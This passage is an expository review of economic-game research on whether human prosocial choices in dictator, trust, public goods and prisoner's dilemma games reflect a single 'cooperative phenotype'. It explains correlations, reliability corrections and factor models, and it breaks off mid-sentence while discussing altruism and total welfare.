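# Is cooperativeness one trait or several? Evidence from games played by people and AI agents

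## The games and the statistics behind the question

Economic games are short experiments in which people make choices about real money under fixed rules, and in most of them each player's choice changes what someone else earns. Psychologists and economists use them to measure prosociality, the willingness to give up something to benefit others. Many studies use a single game, while others have the same people play several, called a battery, and compare each person's choices across games.

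A participant receives ten euros and gives three to a stranger she will never meet. She then joins three other people in a second game, in which each of the four can pay into a common pot that benefits them all. Are people who share in the first game more likely to contribute in the second, and if so, can one number describe both choices? Some researchers think so, and use the term "cooperative phenotype" for a stable tendency to give something up to benefit others across different games. Whether they are right depends partly on what each game requires of a player and partly on what correlations can establish, which is less than it may seem.

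### Rules, payoffs and the self-interested prediction

Game theory does not specify what players want. The usual baseline assumes that each player cares only about her own money and expects the same of everyone else. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) use this baseline throughout *Economic Games*, their guide to the field, and interpret departures from it as signs of either error or some concern for other people's outcomes. The predictions below apply to strangers who meet once and stay anonymous. If the same players meet repeatedly, a selfish person may cooperate just to keep the others cooperating.

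In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who makes no decisions. If the dictator receives ten euros and gives three, she keeps seven. A self-interested dictator gives nothing. Her choice determines only how the ten euros are divided, because the total is fixed.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Game theorists solve games played in turns by working backwards from the last move. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing, so a self-interested proposer offers the smallest unit available. Experimenters often ask responders beforehand how they would react to every possible offer (the strategy method), which shows the lowest offer each person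 would accept. A proposer's offer is harder to interpret than a dictator's gift, because a perfectly selfish proposer who fears rejection will also offer a substantial amount.

In the trust game, two players, a trustor and a trustee, start with the same sum, say ten euros. The trustor may send any part of hers to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the trustee may send back any part of the multiplied amount. If the trustor sends all ten, the trustee holds forty, and if the trustee then returns fifteen, the trustor ends with fifteen and the trustee with twenty-five. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, and a trustor who foresees this sends nothing, so both stay at ten. Researchers score the two roles separately, commonly taking sending as a measure of trust and returning as a measure of trustworthiness.

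In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In Thielmann and colleagues' version, each earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 1. A player therefore earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (7 instead of 5) or defects (3 instead of 1). But if both players follow their self-interest and defect, they earn 6 in total, instead of the 10 they would have earned by cooperating.

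The public goods game carries the same conflict into a group. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens and paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token that anyone put into a common project. A player's payoff is therefore

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44. Each token a player contributes reduces her own earnings by 0.6 and raises the group's total earnings by 0.6, so a self-interested player contributes nothing, whatever she expects the others to do.

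Real players depart from the baseline in all of these games. The averages below are those that Thielmann and colleagues report, mostly from meta-analyses.

| Decision | Self-interested player | Typical play |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | Gives nothing | About 30% of the sum; roughly a third of dictators give nothing |
| Ultimatum proposer's offer | Offers the smallest unit | About 40% of the sum |
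| Ultimatum responder's reply | Accepts any positive offer | Rejects nearly all offers below 10%, hardly any of 40% or more |
| Trustor's transfer | Sends nothing | About half of the starting sum |
| Trustee's return | Returns nothing | About 37% of the tripled amount |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | 47% cooperate, with a range from 5% to 97% across studies |
| Public goods contribution | Contributes nothing | About 40% of the starting sum |

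Averages like these can't show whether cooperativeness is one trait or several. Dictators could give 30% on average and group members contribute 40%, even if entirely different people were generous in each game. There is also some reason to expect people to behave differently across the games, because a gift in the dictator game only moves money from one person to another, while contributing to a public good or sending money in the trust game increases the total. Someone who cares about the total but not about equality therefore has a reason to contribute to a public good but not to give in the dictator game.

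Punishment games let players spend money to reduce another player's earnings. Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to their public goods game, in which players saw what each member of the group had contributed and could assign points to one another. Each point cut the target's first-stage earnings by a tenth. The price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. A contributor who assigned three points to the free rider in the example above would pay 4 tokens and cost him 13.2 of his 44. A self-interested player with no future dealings to protect would never pay to punish, so nobody would have a punishment to fear and contributions should stay at zero. But players did punish, and in groups that stayed together for ten periods, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last one. In a battery of games, a contribution made under threat of punishment is therefore weaker evidence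 of prosociality than the same contribution made without it, because a selfish player may contribute merely to avoid the fine.

Punishment in that game is second-party punishment because the punisher has lost money through the free riding. Under the definition in *The effect of altruistic tendency on fairness in third-party punishment*, rejecting an unfair ultimatum offer is also second-party punishment. In third-party punishment, the punisher is an observer whom the act did not harm. In the version in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, a dictator divides 10 points with a recipient while the observer holds 5 points of her own, and each point she spends takes three from the dictator. If she spends two points on a dictator who kept all 10, he ends with 4 and she ends with 3. Here too, a self-interested observer would spend nothing. Punishing, like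 giving, leaves the person who does it with less, but it immediately harms the target, and the rules don't determine whether a punisher should score high or low on cooperativeness.

### Correlation and measurement noise

A battery yields a table with one row for each person and one column for each score. The correlation between two columns measures how closely they move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is calculated by converting each score to the number of standard deviations above or below its column's mean, multiplying each person's two converted scores, and averaging the products. If gifts and contributions correlate at 0.50, a straight-line prediction for someone who gives one standard deviation more than average is that they will contribute half a standard deviation more than average. The square of the correlation, here 25%, is the share of the variance in one score that the other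 can predict. When all or nearly all the correlations in a battery are positive, psychologists call this a positive manifold.

Single choices in games are noisy. People misread instructions, press the wrong key, or happen to feel generous that day. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that does not come from noise, so it is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a random one. If the noise in one game has nothing to do with the noise in another, it widens the spread of each score without adding anything to what the scores have in common, and the observed correlation comes out smaller than the true one. This shrinkage is attenuation, and a simple formula reverses it:

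true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

If two games each have a reliability of 0.5 and their observed correlation is 0.25, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.25 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50. The underlying tendencies may therefore be moderately related, even though the game scores correlate only weakly because they measure those tendencies poorly.

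The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 participants, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.25 runs from about 0.06 to 0.43, and the correction widens it to about 0.11 to 0.85. The correction also assumes that the noise in different games is unrelated. If a good mood raises giving in every game of the session, it inflates the observed correlation, and dividing by a number below 1 inflates it further.

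Reliability can't be estimated from one choice in one game, so researchers have to repeat the measurement. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, had people make each of three decisions six times and obtained reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.95. These values are high, but the rounds followed one another within a single session, so anything that affected a person's choices throughout that session counts as signal. The same people might choose differently a month later, and a reliability computed across that month could be a good deal lower.

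### One factor, and why three games cannot test it

The claim that one disposition lies behind several games has an exact form. Let F be an unobserved quantity, a latent variable or factor, on which people differ. Each score is then partly F and partly something else:

xᵢ = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the standardised score in game i, and the loading λᵢ is the strength of that game's relation to the factor F. The error term eᵢ contains everything else that affects the score, including noise and effects specific to that game. The model assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with F and with one another, so scores in different games are correlated only through F.

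That assumption produces a sharp prediction. To find the correlation between two games, multiply their equations and average over people. Every term that contains an error averages to zero, the average of F² is 1 because F is standardised, and what remains is

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ.

The correlation between any two scores must equal the product of their loadings. A general factor is one on which all or nearly all the scores load in the same direction.

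Three correlations will serve as an example. In the data of McAuliffe and colleagues, dictators' gifts correlated at 0.54 with what the same people sent as trustors and at 0.56 with what they returned as trustees, while sending and returning correlated at 0.47. (These are correlations between latent variables, which means that the statistical model has already removed the noise from round to round.) For the dictator game's loading, multiply the two correlations in which it appears and divide by the one in which it does not. The other two loadings cancel:

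λ² = 0.54 × 0.56 ÷ 0.47 = 0.643, so λ = 0.80.

The same steps give 0.67 for sending and 0.70 for returning. Multiplying the values in pairs shows that one factor reproduces the data perfectly: 0.80 × 0.67 = 0.54, 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 and 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47.

But the model would have reproduced almost any three positive correlations, because they supply three equations and it has three loadings to solve for. Correlations of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 look quite different, but they also fit one factor exactly, with loadings of 0.87, 0.58 and 0.35. The only exceptions are sets in which one correlation is smaller than the product of the other two. For 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20, the formula gives a loading of 1.34, which is impossible for a standardised score. Unless they produce an impossible loading like this, three games cannot test the hypothesis of a single disposition.

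Positive correlations between games also can't distinguish a general cooperative disposition from other explanations. Suppose three games all correlate with one another at 0.30. A single general factor with a loading of 0.55 on every game would produce these correlations. They would also arise without any general disposition if three unrelated motives each affected only two of the games and accounted for 30% of the variance in each of those two.

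A fourth game makes the model testable, because four games yield six correlations and the model has only four loadings to estimate. Suppose a public goods game joins the three decisions above and correlates at 0.48 with the dictator game. Its loading must then be 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.60, and the model predicts correlations of about 0.40 with sending and 0.42 with returning. The measured correlations could differ from these predictions. With n games, the number of such checks, called the degrees of freedom, is n(n − 1)/2 − n, which gives none for three games, two for four and five for five. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* reports an experiment in which the same people made decisions in ten different situations. Using one score per situation would give 35 degrees of freedom.

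### Counting factors

With more than a handful of scores, researchers need a way to decide how many factors are needed to explain the correlations. Many begin with eigenvalues, which are the variances of certain weighted sums of the standardised scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum that varies most from person to person. The next is the variance of the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of scores. For the correlations of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.47, they are 2.05, 0.53 and 0.42, so the first weighted sum accounts for 2.05 of the 3 units of variance, or 68%.

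These weighted sums are principal components, which people often confuse with factors. A component summarizes the scores using all their variance, including noise and whatever is particular to each game. A factor is a hypothesis about what the scores have in common, with the remaining variance assigned to error terms. In the same data, the three decisions have loadings of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.82 on the first component, which accounts for 68% of the variance, and 0.80, 0.67 and 0.70 on the single factor, which accounts for 53%. Every data set has a first component, even if its scores are unrelated (with three such scores it would account for about 33% of the variance), so the existence of a component is not evidence of a trait.

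In any sample, chance correlations push the first few eigenvalues above 1, even when the scores are unrelated in the population. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates many sets of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors whose real eigenvalues exceed the random ones. McAuliffe and colleagues did this with 1,000 simulated data sets for 18 scores, which came from six rounds of each of three decisions. Three of the real eigenvalues exceeded the random ones.

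Parallel analysis usually accompanies exploratory factor analysis, in which every score may load on every factor and the researcher looks for a pattern in the result. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which scores load on which factors, fixes the other loadings at zero, and checks how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. Several measures of this fit are in common use. The chi-square statistic measures the total discrepancy between model and data, and should be close to the degrees of freedom if the model is correct; in large samples, even trivial errors can raise it well above that. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and many researchers consider values below about 0.06 good. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between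 an observed correlation and the one the model implies. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) compares the model with one in which no scores correlate, and is close to 1 for good models.

The same 18 scores show what a clear difference looks like.

| Model | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | RMSEA | SRMR | TLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor for all 18 choices | 1123.44 (135) | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.587 |
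| Three correlated factors, one per decision | 174.32 (132) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.982 |

A one-factor model fits badly here, but that does not rule out a general disposition to cooperate. The test rejects only the idea that a person's six dictator choices resemble one another no more than they resemble her choices as a trustor, which few people would have believed. The three factors in the better model still correlate at 0.53 to 0.63, and testing whether a single disposition lies behind those correlations runs into the three-score problem again. Eighteen choices from three decisions describe each decision well, but they provide little more evidence about a general factor than three scores would.

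### A general factor with narrower ones beside it

Hardly anyone who believes in a cooperative disposition thinks that it is all there is to a game. A bifactor model gives that more moderate view a mathematical form. Each score loads on one general factor and also on a narrower one that it shares only with similar scores:

score = (general loading × G) + (specific loading × S) + error

The general factor G is uncorrelated with the specific factors. Suppose the specific factors are also uncorrelated with one another, and every round of every game has a general loading of 0.70 and a specific loading of 0.60. Two rounds of the same game then correlate at 0.70² + 0.60² = 0.85, and two rounds of different games correlate at 0.70² = 0.49. The model can therefore account for both the strong correlations within a game and the weaker ones between games in the 18 scores.

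A bifactor model needs more data than most batteries provide. McAuliffe and colleagues put the minimum for the type they used at three scores per specific factor, so it cannot be fitted to a study in which people play each game once. In such a study, the variance specific to each game is counted as error, along with the noise. In their version, one decision serves as the reference and has no specific factor. The general factor represents the reliable part of that decision, and the model measures how far the other games share in it. They chose the trustee's return as the reference, arguing that reciprocity, equity and equality all favor paying the trustor back. The model would have fitted exactly as well with the dictator's gift as the reference, but its general factor would have meant something slightly different. Because the data cannot show which reference is right, readers need to know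 which game defined the "general factor of cooperation" in a model of this type.

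## Evidence that giving, trusting and contributing go together in people

The term "cooperative phenotype" comes from *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014). In biology, a phenotype is an observable characteristic of an organism, whether it comes from genes or upbringing. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand concluded that people have a "domain-general and temporally stable inclination towards paying costs to benefit others". They argued that this general prosocial trait contributes substantially to every cooperative decision they studied, but noted that some decisions also depend on what a player expects others to do, or on a preference for reciprocity, equity or efficiency.

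That conclusion combines three claims: scores correlate across games, they are stable over time, and one factor accounts for them. Each could be true without the others. Someone could give generously in every dictator game for twenty years and never contribute to a public good. Scores could correlate across games one afternoon because some participants were in a good mood, and no longer correlate a week later. Even correlations that last for months could come from several overlapping motives rather than one factor.

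Peysakhovich and colleagues collected decisions from over 1,400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to McAuliffe and colleagues, the factor analysis used 576 participants who played one round each of the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, the public goods game and a series of punishment games. The four cooperative decisions loaded on one factor and the punishment decisions on another. A participant's average over the four cooperative decisions also predicted how strongly they endorsed cooperative values in a questionnaire. It did not predict how cooperatively they reported having behaved in the past, which counts somewhat against the disposition being general.

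### The same people in different games

Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, followed the same people through two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game in both roles, a dictator game and a faith game. (In a faith game, a player chooses between a fixed sum and whatever share an unknown dictator has decided to give her.) Several months separated any two of the games, yet the researchers found what they call strong consistency across them. A passing mood can't last that long, and few people would remember their earlier choices and try to match them.

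The participants' expectations were also consistent, and people who expected others to be prosocial tended to be prosocial themselves. Choosing the dictator's share in a faith game costs nobody anything and benefits nobody else, so it reflects optimism about other people. Part of the consistency that Yamagishi and colleagues found may therefore come from stable beliefs about others rather than a willingness to pay to benefit them.

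*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) is the largest replication, with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Most were members of the Norwegian Citizen Panel, which recruits by sending letters to a random sample from the national population registry. In the first wave, panel members played a dictator game, and some also played a public goods game. In the second wave, about four months later, some played a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game with punishment, in which they first chose how much to share and could then reduce, at no cost to themselves, the earnings of whoever shared the least among three randomly drawn players.

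The headline number of 7,000 is misleading here because a correlation between two games can only use people who played both. Of the 5,244 Norwegians who played the dictator game, only 605 also played the public goods game. The table gives each correlation, the number of people it is based on, and the 95% interval calculated from the two.

| Sample | Games compared | Correlation | People | 95% interval |
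|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Dictator and public goods | 0.22 | 605 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Norway | Dictator and prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 915 | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| Norway | Public goods and prisoner's dilemma | 0.13 | 456 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Norway | Dictator and dictator with punishment | 0.25 | 902 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Norway | Public goods and dictator with punishment | 0.24 | 450 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
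| Norway | Prisoner's dilemma and dictator with punishment | 0.12 | 1,026 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| United States | Dictator and public goods | 0.31 | 582 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Austria | Dictator and public goods | 0.13 | 320 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Sweden | Dictator and public goods | 0.12 | 199 | −0.02 to 0.25 |

All nine correlations are positive, as the cooperative phenotype hypothesis predicts, but they are small. Among Norwegians, for example, a correlation of 0.22 means that giving in the dictator game accounts for about 5% of the variance in contributions to a public good.

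Reigstad and colleagues describe the American, Swedish and Austrian results as qualitatively similar. That seems generous, since the American correlation is more than twice as large as either of the others, and the gap is larger than sampling error would usually produce. But the gap may have little to do with nationality, because the Americans were adults who took part over the web, while the Swedes and Austrians were students in a laboratory.

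The Norwegian stakes were also unusual. A dictator divided 2,000 kroner, a substantial sum, but the researchers drew only two people from the whole sample to play for real money, so the choices were close to hypothetical for any one participant. The public goods game was unusual too, because it excluded one of the three players at random before the other two divided the pot. It is hard to know whether these features weakened or strengthened the correlations.

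A New Zealand study avoided the problem of remote stakes. For *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023), Claessens, Sibley and colleagues invited members of a national panel drawn from the electoral roll to play games online in evening sessions of 14 to 97 people. Participants knew that they were playing with real people who were online at the same time. Every game counted towards their pay, and the 991 people in the final sample earned an average bonus of about 25 New Zealand dollars on top of a 20-dollar fee.

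The researchers also added a stag hunt, which is a coordination game. Each of four players has 50 points and can put 30 of them into a shared project. If all four contribute, the project doubles the points and divides them equally, so everyone ends with 80. If any player does not contribute, the contributions are lost and the contributors end with 20. A selfish player who is confident that the others will contribute does best by contributing too, unlike in a public goods game.

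Most of the cooperative decisions correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.08 and 0.29. These correlations were no stronger with live opponents and real payment for everyone than with the Norwegian lottery. The stag hunt grouped with the other cooperative decisions, although nobody in that game can profit from exploiting a contributor. This extends the pattern to a new kind of game, but also makes it harder to interpret as altruism.

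Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, used the same game sessions as the article on ideology, so the two articles count as one replication of the correlations between games. They estimated a single cooperation score for each of 897 people from five decisions. The score correlated at 0.16 with belief in human-caused climate change and at 0.10 with having made sacrifices to protect the environment. Claessens and colleagues noted that the smallest significant correlation Peysakhovich and colleagues found between game play and real-world cooperation was 0.15. In the ideology article, people who favored hierarchy between social groups had lower cooperation scores (standardized coefficient −0.24). These relations are weak, but similar in size to many of the correlations between games.

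*Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism* (Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) lists five studies in different populations that found correlations across cooperative games. David Rand, who co-wrote the paper that named the cooperative phenotype, is an author of two of them. The other three are by Yamagishi and colleagues, Reigstad and colleagues, and Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016), so the finding doesn't depend on one research group.

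Mosleh and colleagues, again including Rand, also compared behavior in two games among 4,846 Mechanical Turk workers. In the first, two teams voted on which would earn the larger payment, and nobody earned anything unless one side reached a large majority. People who gave more in the dictator game that followed had been slightly more willing to vote for the other team when it was ahead (standardized coefficients of 0.05 early in the voting and 0.08 late in it). Switching sides also protected the voter's own earnings, so this is a weak test of whether people who pay to help in one setting do so in another.

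### Types that do not carry over

Individuals can be very inconsistent even when a large sample shows a positive correlation. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games Predicts Behavior in Incentive-Matched Binary Dilemmas*, examined that inconsistency by making two games as alike as possible. Earlier studies had compared games that differed in payoffs, number of choices and wording, any of which could explain why someone was generous in one game and selfish in the other.

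In their public goods game, four players had 20 points each. Each participant stated how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Economists use such answers to sort people into types, such as free riders, who contribute nothing whatever the others do, and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when the others contribute more. Of the 114 people in the analysis, 89 were conditional cooperators and 13 were free riders.

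The same people then made choices in games with only two options, cooperate or defect, with payoffs taken from the public goods game. In the version that corresponds to a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was equivalent to contributing all 20 points and defecting was equivalent to contributing 5. In some choices, participants already knew that the other player would cooperate. A conditional cooperator should then cooperate too, and a free rider should defect.

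As predicted, most of the free riders (85%) defected, but 51% of the conditional cooperators also defected. For conditional cooperators, a label that correctly described how they responded to other people's contributions in one game predicted their choice in a game with equivalent payoffs about as well as a coin toss. Across all the comparisons, 28% of responses were clear reversals, in which the person cooperated in the two-option game after contributing no more than the equivalent of defection, or defected after contributing at least the equivalent of cooperation.

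Still, there were fewer reversals than there would be if choices in the two games were unrelated. In the prisoner's dilemma where the other player was known to cooperate, 21% of the 24 people who had contributed 5 points or fewer in the public goods game cooperated, compared with 53% of the 60 who had contributed everything. About 33 of these 84 people (39%) were therefore reversals, while unrelated choices with the same overall rate of cooperation would have produced about 53%.

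Sorting people into types also discards information. A person who matches half of what others give and a person who matches all of it are both labelled conditional cooperators. When Mullett and colleagues used the details of each person's responses instead of the label, the public goods game did significantly predict choices in the other games. The predictions were no worse when the two games had different payoff structures, such as a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Mullett and colleagues interpret this as a stable prosocial trait that different people express through different strategies in different tasks. The data fit that interpretation, but the sample had only 13 free riders, too few to say much about how the types differ.

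Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) also found mixed results. Players' choices were correlated across four games, but most players did not behave as one leading theory of fairness would predict from their choices in the other games. This is evidence against the idea that people follow the same fixed rule in every game. It is weaker evidence against the claim by Peysakhovich and colleagues, because they describe tendencies and allow for each game to have its own influences on behavior.

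### How much of the weakness is noise

The Norwegian and New Zealand participants made each decision only once per session. In McAuliffe and colleagues' six-round data, the correlations between latent variables ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, well above any correlation in the table. Noise might explain the difference.

The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability of several rounds to the reliability of one. If six rounds together have reliability R, then

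reliability of one round = R ÷ (6 − 5R).

The reliability R was 0.91 for the dictator game, 0.95 for the trustor's decision and 0.92 for the trustee's, which gives single-round values of 0.63, 0.76 and 0.66. If the participants had played only once, the correlation between giving and sending would have been about 0.54 × √(0.63 × 0.76) = 0.37 instead of 0.54. By the same calculation, the correlation between giving and returning would have fallen from 0.56 to 0.36, and the correlation between sending and returning from 0.47 to 0.33. Noise from round to round would thus have reduced each correlation by about a third, to near the American correlation of 0.31 between dictator and public goods games.

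If both games have a reliability of 0.63, correcting for measurement error raises the Norwegian correlation of 0.22 only to 0.35 and barely changes the correlation of 0.05 between the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. A game with two options also hides some differences between players, because strong and weak inclinations to cooperate lead to the same choice. If half the players cooperate, this typically shrinks a correlation by about a fifth. Correcting for that as well raises the correlation of 0.05 to only 0.09.

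These corrections account only for noise within a session, and choices may vary much more from month to month. In Norway, what people gave as dictators in the first wave correlated at only 0.25 with what they gave in the dictator game with punishment four months later. If the two games measured the same thing, 0.25 would be the reliability of a single gift across that period. Assuming the same reliability for the public goods game, the correlation of 0.22 between giving and contributing would correct to 0.88, making the two nearly interchangeable.

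That figure is certainly too high. The threat of punishment gives selfish players a reason to share, so part of the difference between the two waves comes from the game rather than from noise. The 0.22 also comes from a single wave, where a passing mood could have raised both scores. The true correlation could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about a third to well above a half, depending mostly on how much people's generosity varies over months.

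Another comparison in the same data doesn't require assuming a reliability. First-wave contributions to the public good correlated with second-wave gifts at 0.24, almost exactly as strongly as first-wave gifts did. If people had strong, lasting habits that applied only to dividing money with a stranger, their earlier gifts should have predicted their later gifts better than their contributions did. This is perhaps the best Norwegian evidence for a general tendency, but the intervals around the two correlations are wide enough that moderate habits of that kind could have gone undetected.

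Some of the noise comes from people misunderstanding the games rather than from fluctuating generosity. In the New Zealand sample, 323 of the 897 people in the climate analysis failed at least one comprehension question about the four cooperative games. Claessens and colleagues had planned to exclude these people, but instead kept them and adjusted statistically for comprehension. The main results were the same either way.

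### Stability over time

For cooperativeness to be a disposition, individuals must keep their rank relative to others over time. A group's average level of cooperation can't establish this, because it can stay the same while free riders and contributors trade places, or change while everyone keeps their rank. McAuliffe and colleagues brought 200 of their participants back at least a week after the first session. The average gift fell from 36% to 29% of the dictator's money, while the average transfer by trustors hardly changed (50% and 49%). These averages don't show whether the people who were more generous in the first session were still more generous in the second.

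The same caution applies to one of the Norwegian findings, which compares averages. Average cooperation was about 48% in the first wave and did not change detectably in the second. Reigstad and colleagues compared this with the American data of Peysakhovich and colleagues, where average cooperation fell by about 5 percentage points more than in Norway, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

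The evidence about individuals comes from grouping people by what they did first. Participants who had given nothing in both the dictator game and the public goods game cooperated about 30% of the time in the second Norwegian wave. Those who had given intermediate amounts cooperated roughly 50% of the time, and those who had given everything in both games about 60%. In the United States, the rate was 21% for people who had given nothing and similar to the Norwegian rates for the other two groups. The groups therefore stayed in the same order, but the gap between the extremes shrank from the full range of the scale to about 30 percentage points in Norway and 40 in the United States. Some of the shrinkage will come from the change of games, since the second Norwegian wave combined a prisoner's dilemma with a dictator game in which punishment was possible.

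Reigstad and colleagues also calculated a stability score for each person:

stability = 1 − |average decision in wave 2 − average decision in wave 1|,

with all decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the two countries, 70.8% of people scored above 0.67, which the authors classify as high stability, and 7.5% scored below 0.33. The first number sounds impressive, but this index is not a correlation and can be high without any individual consistency. Imagine that everybody's score in each wave is a random number between 0 and 1, with no connection between the waves. About 55% of people would still land in the "high stability" group. If each wave's score is the average of two such random numbers, the share rises to about 74%, because averages cluster near the middle and are rarely far apart. Real decisions are not distributed like this, so 74% is not the exact benchmark, but an observed share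 of 70.8% provides little evidence that individuals are consistent.

Other researchers have tested the same game twice. Reigstad and colleagues cite Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), who invited students back to the laboratory over five months and found that their willingness to match other people's contributions was stable. They also cite Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014), who studied contributions to public goods in rural Vietnam and found that social preferences were stable over long periods. In Paraguay, however, Chuang and Schechter (2015) found that answers to survey questions were much more stable than choices in games played for money.

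The Vietnamese finding is important because it comes from far outside the universities and online panels that dominate this research. But repeating a single game can show only that a tendency lasts, not how far it extends to other games. A villager who contributes to public goods year after year may simply have a lasting view about public goods. Mullett and colleagues note that in many studies that find a relation between different tasks, the relation is noticeably weaker than that between two attempts at the same task. If so, people have lasting habits specific to particular games, as well as whatever they carry from one game to another.

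Studies that change both the game and the date are therefore more informative than studies that change only one. Yamagishi and colleagues changed both throughout, and the Norwegian panel study did so between waves. The Norwegian correlations across waves range from 0.05 to 0.25. People remain somewhat consistent when both the game and the date change, though in Norway the consistency was too weak to predict what any one person would do.

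### From correlations to one factor

The factor analyses mostly agree. Peysakhovich and colleagues found one factor for cooperation and another for punishment. Claessens and colleagues predicted the same structure before collecting their data in New Zealand, and found it. Parallel analysis also indicated two dimensions, and a confirmatory model with two factors fit the data when the researchers allowed for similarities in how they had measured the decisions. Neither study supports a single factor for everything a player does in these games, because punishment forms a separate factor. One factor may still be enough for the decisions that benefit somebody else.

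The factor explains only part of the variation in those decisions. In New Zealand, two principal components accounted for 44% of the variance in the seven decisions that the original study had also used. Two components would account for about 29% if the seven decisions were unrelated, so the decisions are related, but only loosely. If every pair of cooperative decisions correlated at 0.20, near the middle of the New Zealand range, each decision would have a loading of 0.45 on a single factor. That factor would account for 20% of the variance in each decision, and the other 80% would come from noise and from whatever is specific to that game.

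The one-factor model has four loadings, so the six Norwegian correlations leave two degrees of freedom for a rough test. The three correlations among the dictator game, the public goods game and the dictator game with punishment give loadings of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.53. If the prisoner's dilemma has a loading of 0.20, the model predicts correlations of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.11 with the other three games. The observed values are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.12, and all three predictions fall inside the intervals in the table. The Norwegian data are compatible with one factor, but correlations this small would also fit many other models.

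The prisoner's dilemma is the most direct test of cooperation among the four games, but in this sample it is the least informative about how cooperative people are in the others. The factor accounts for only 4% of the variance in prisoner's dilemma choices, compared with 23% in dictators' gifts, 21% in contributions to the public good and 28% in gifts under the threat of punishment. Some of this gap must be due to the prisoner's dilemma offering just two options, but the correction for this is modest.

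## Whether altruism, fairness and reciprocity can be told apart

One factor can fit the correlations between games even if several motives produce them. A player may contribute to a public good because she wants the others to have more money, because she wants the total to grow, or because she expects everyone else to contribute and would dislike ending up ahead of them. Her contribution looks the same in each case, so to separate these motives, researchers need games in which they would lead to different choices.

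### Five motives and the choices that divide them

Altruism is giving something up so that another person has more, without expecting anything in return. A fairness preference is a willingness to pay to bring payoffs closer to equality or to a shared norm of division. Concern for total welfare is a willingness to pay to increase the sum of everyone's payoffs, no matter who gains. Trust is a willingness to risk one's own money because one expects another person to behave well, so it is partly a belief. Positive reciprocity is giving something up to return another person's kindness. The table gives a choice that distinguishes the two in each pair.

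| Motives | Choice | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, fairness | Pay 1 euro so that someone who is already richer gains 3 | Altruism favors paying; fairness opposes it, because the gap grows |
| Altruism, total welfare | Pay 2 euros so that a stranger gains 1 | Altruism favors paying; the total falls |
| Altruism, trust | Send money that the experimenter triples to someone who cannot send any back | Altruism favors sending; trust gives no reason to |
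| Altruism, reciprocity | Give 5 euros to a past helper or 10 to a stranger | Altruism favors the stranger; reciprocity favors the helper |
| Fairness, total welfare | Take 5 euros each, or 5 for oneself and 12 for the other player | Fairness favors the equal split; total welfare favors the unequal one |
| Fairness, trust | Send money to a trustee who starts with the same sum | Trust favors sending; fairness does not, because payoffs are already equal |
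| Fairness, reciprocity | Repay a favor from someone who is already richer | Reciprocity favors repaying; fairness opposes it |
| Total welfare, trust | Hand over 10 euros, of which a partner receives 8, expecting her to pay back 12 | Trust favors the deal; the total falls |
| Total welfare, reciprocity | Return money to a trustor when the experimenter does not multiply it | Reciprocity favors returning; the total is the same either way |
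| Trust, reciprocity | Repay a trustor in the last move of a game | Reciprocity favors repaying; nothing is at risk, so trust has no role |

Altruism and a concern for total welfare are especially hard to separate when there are only two players. Suppose an altruist values each euro that the other player gets at w times a euro of her own, so that she maximizes

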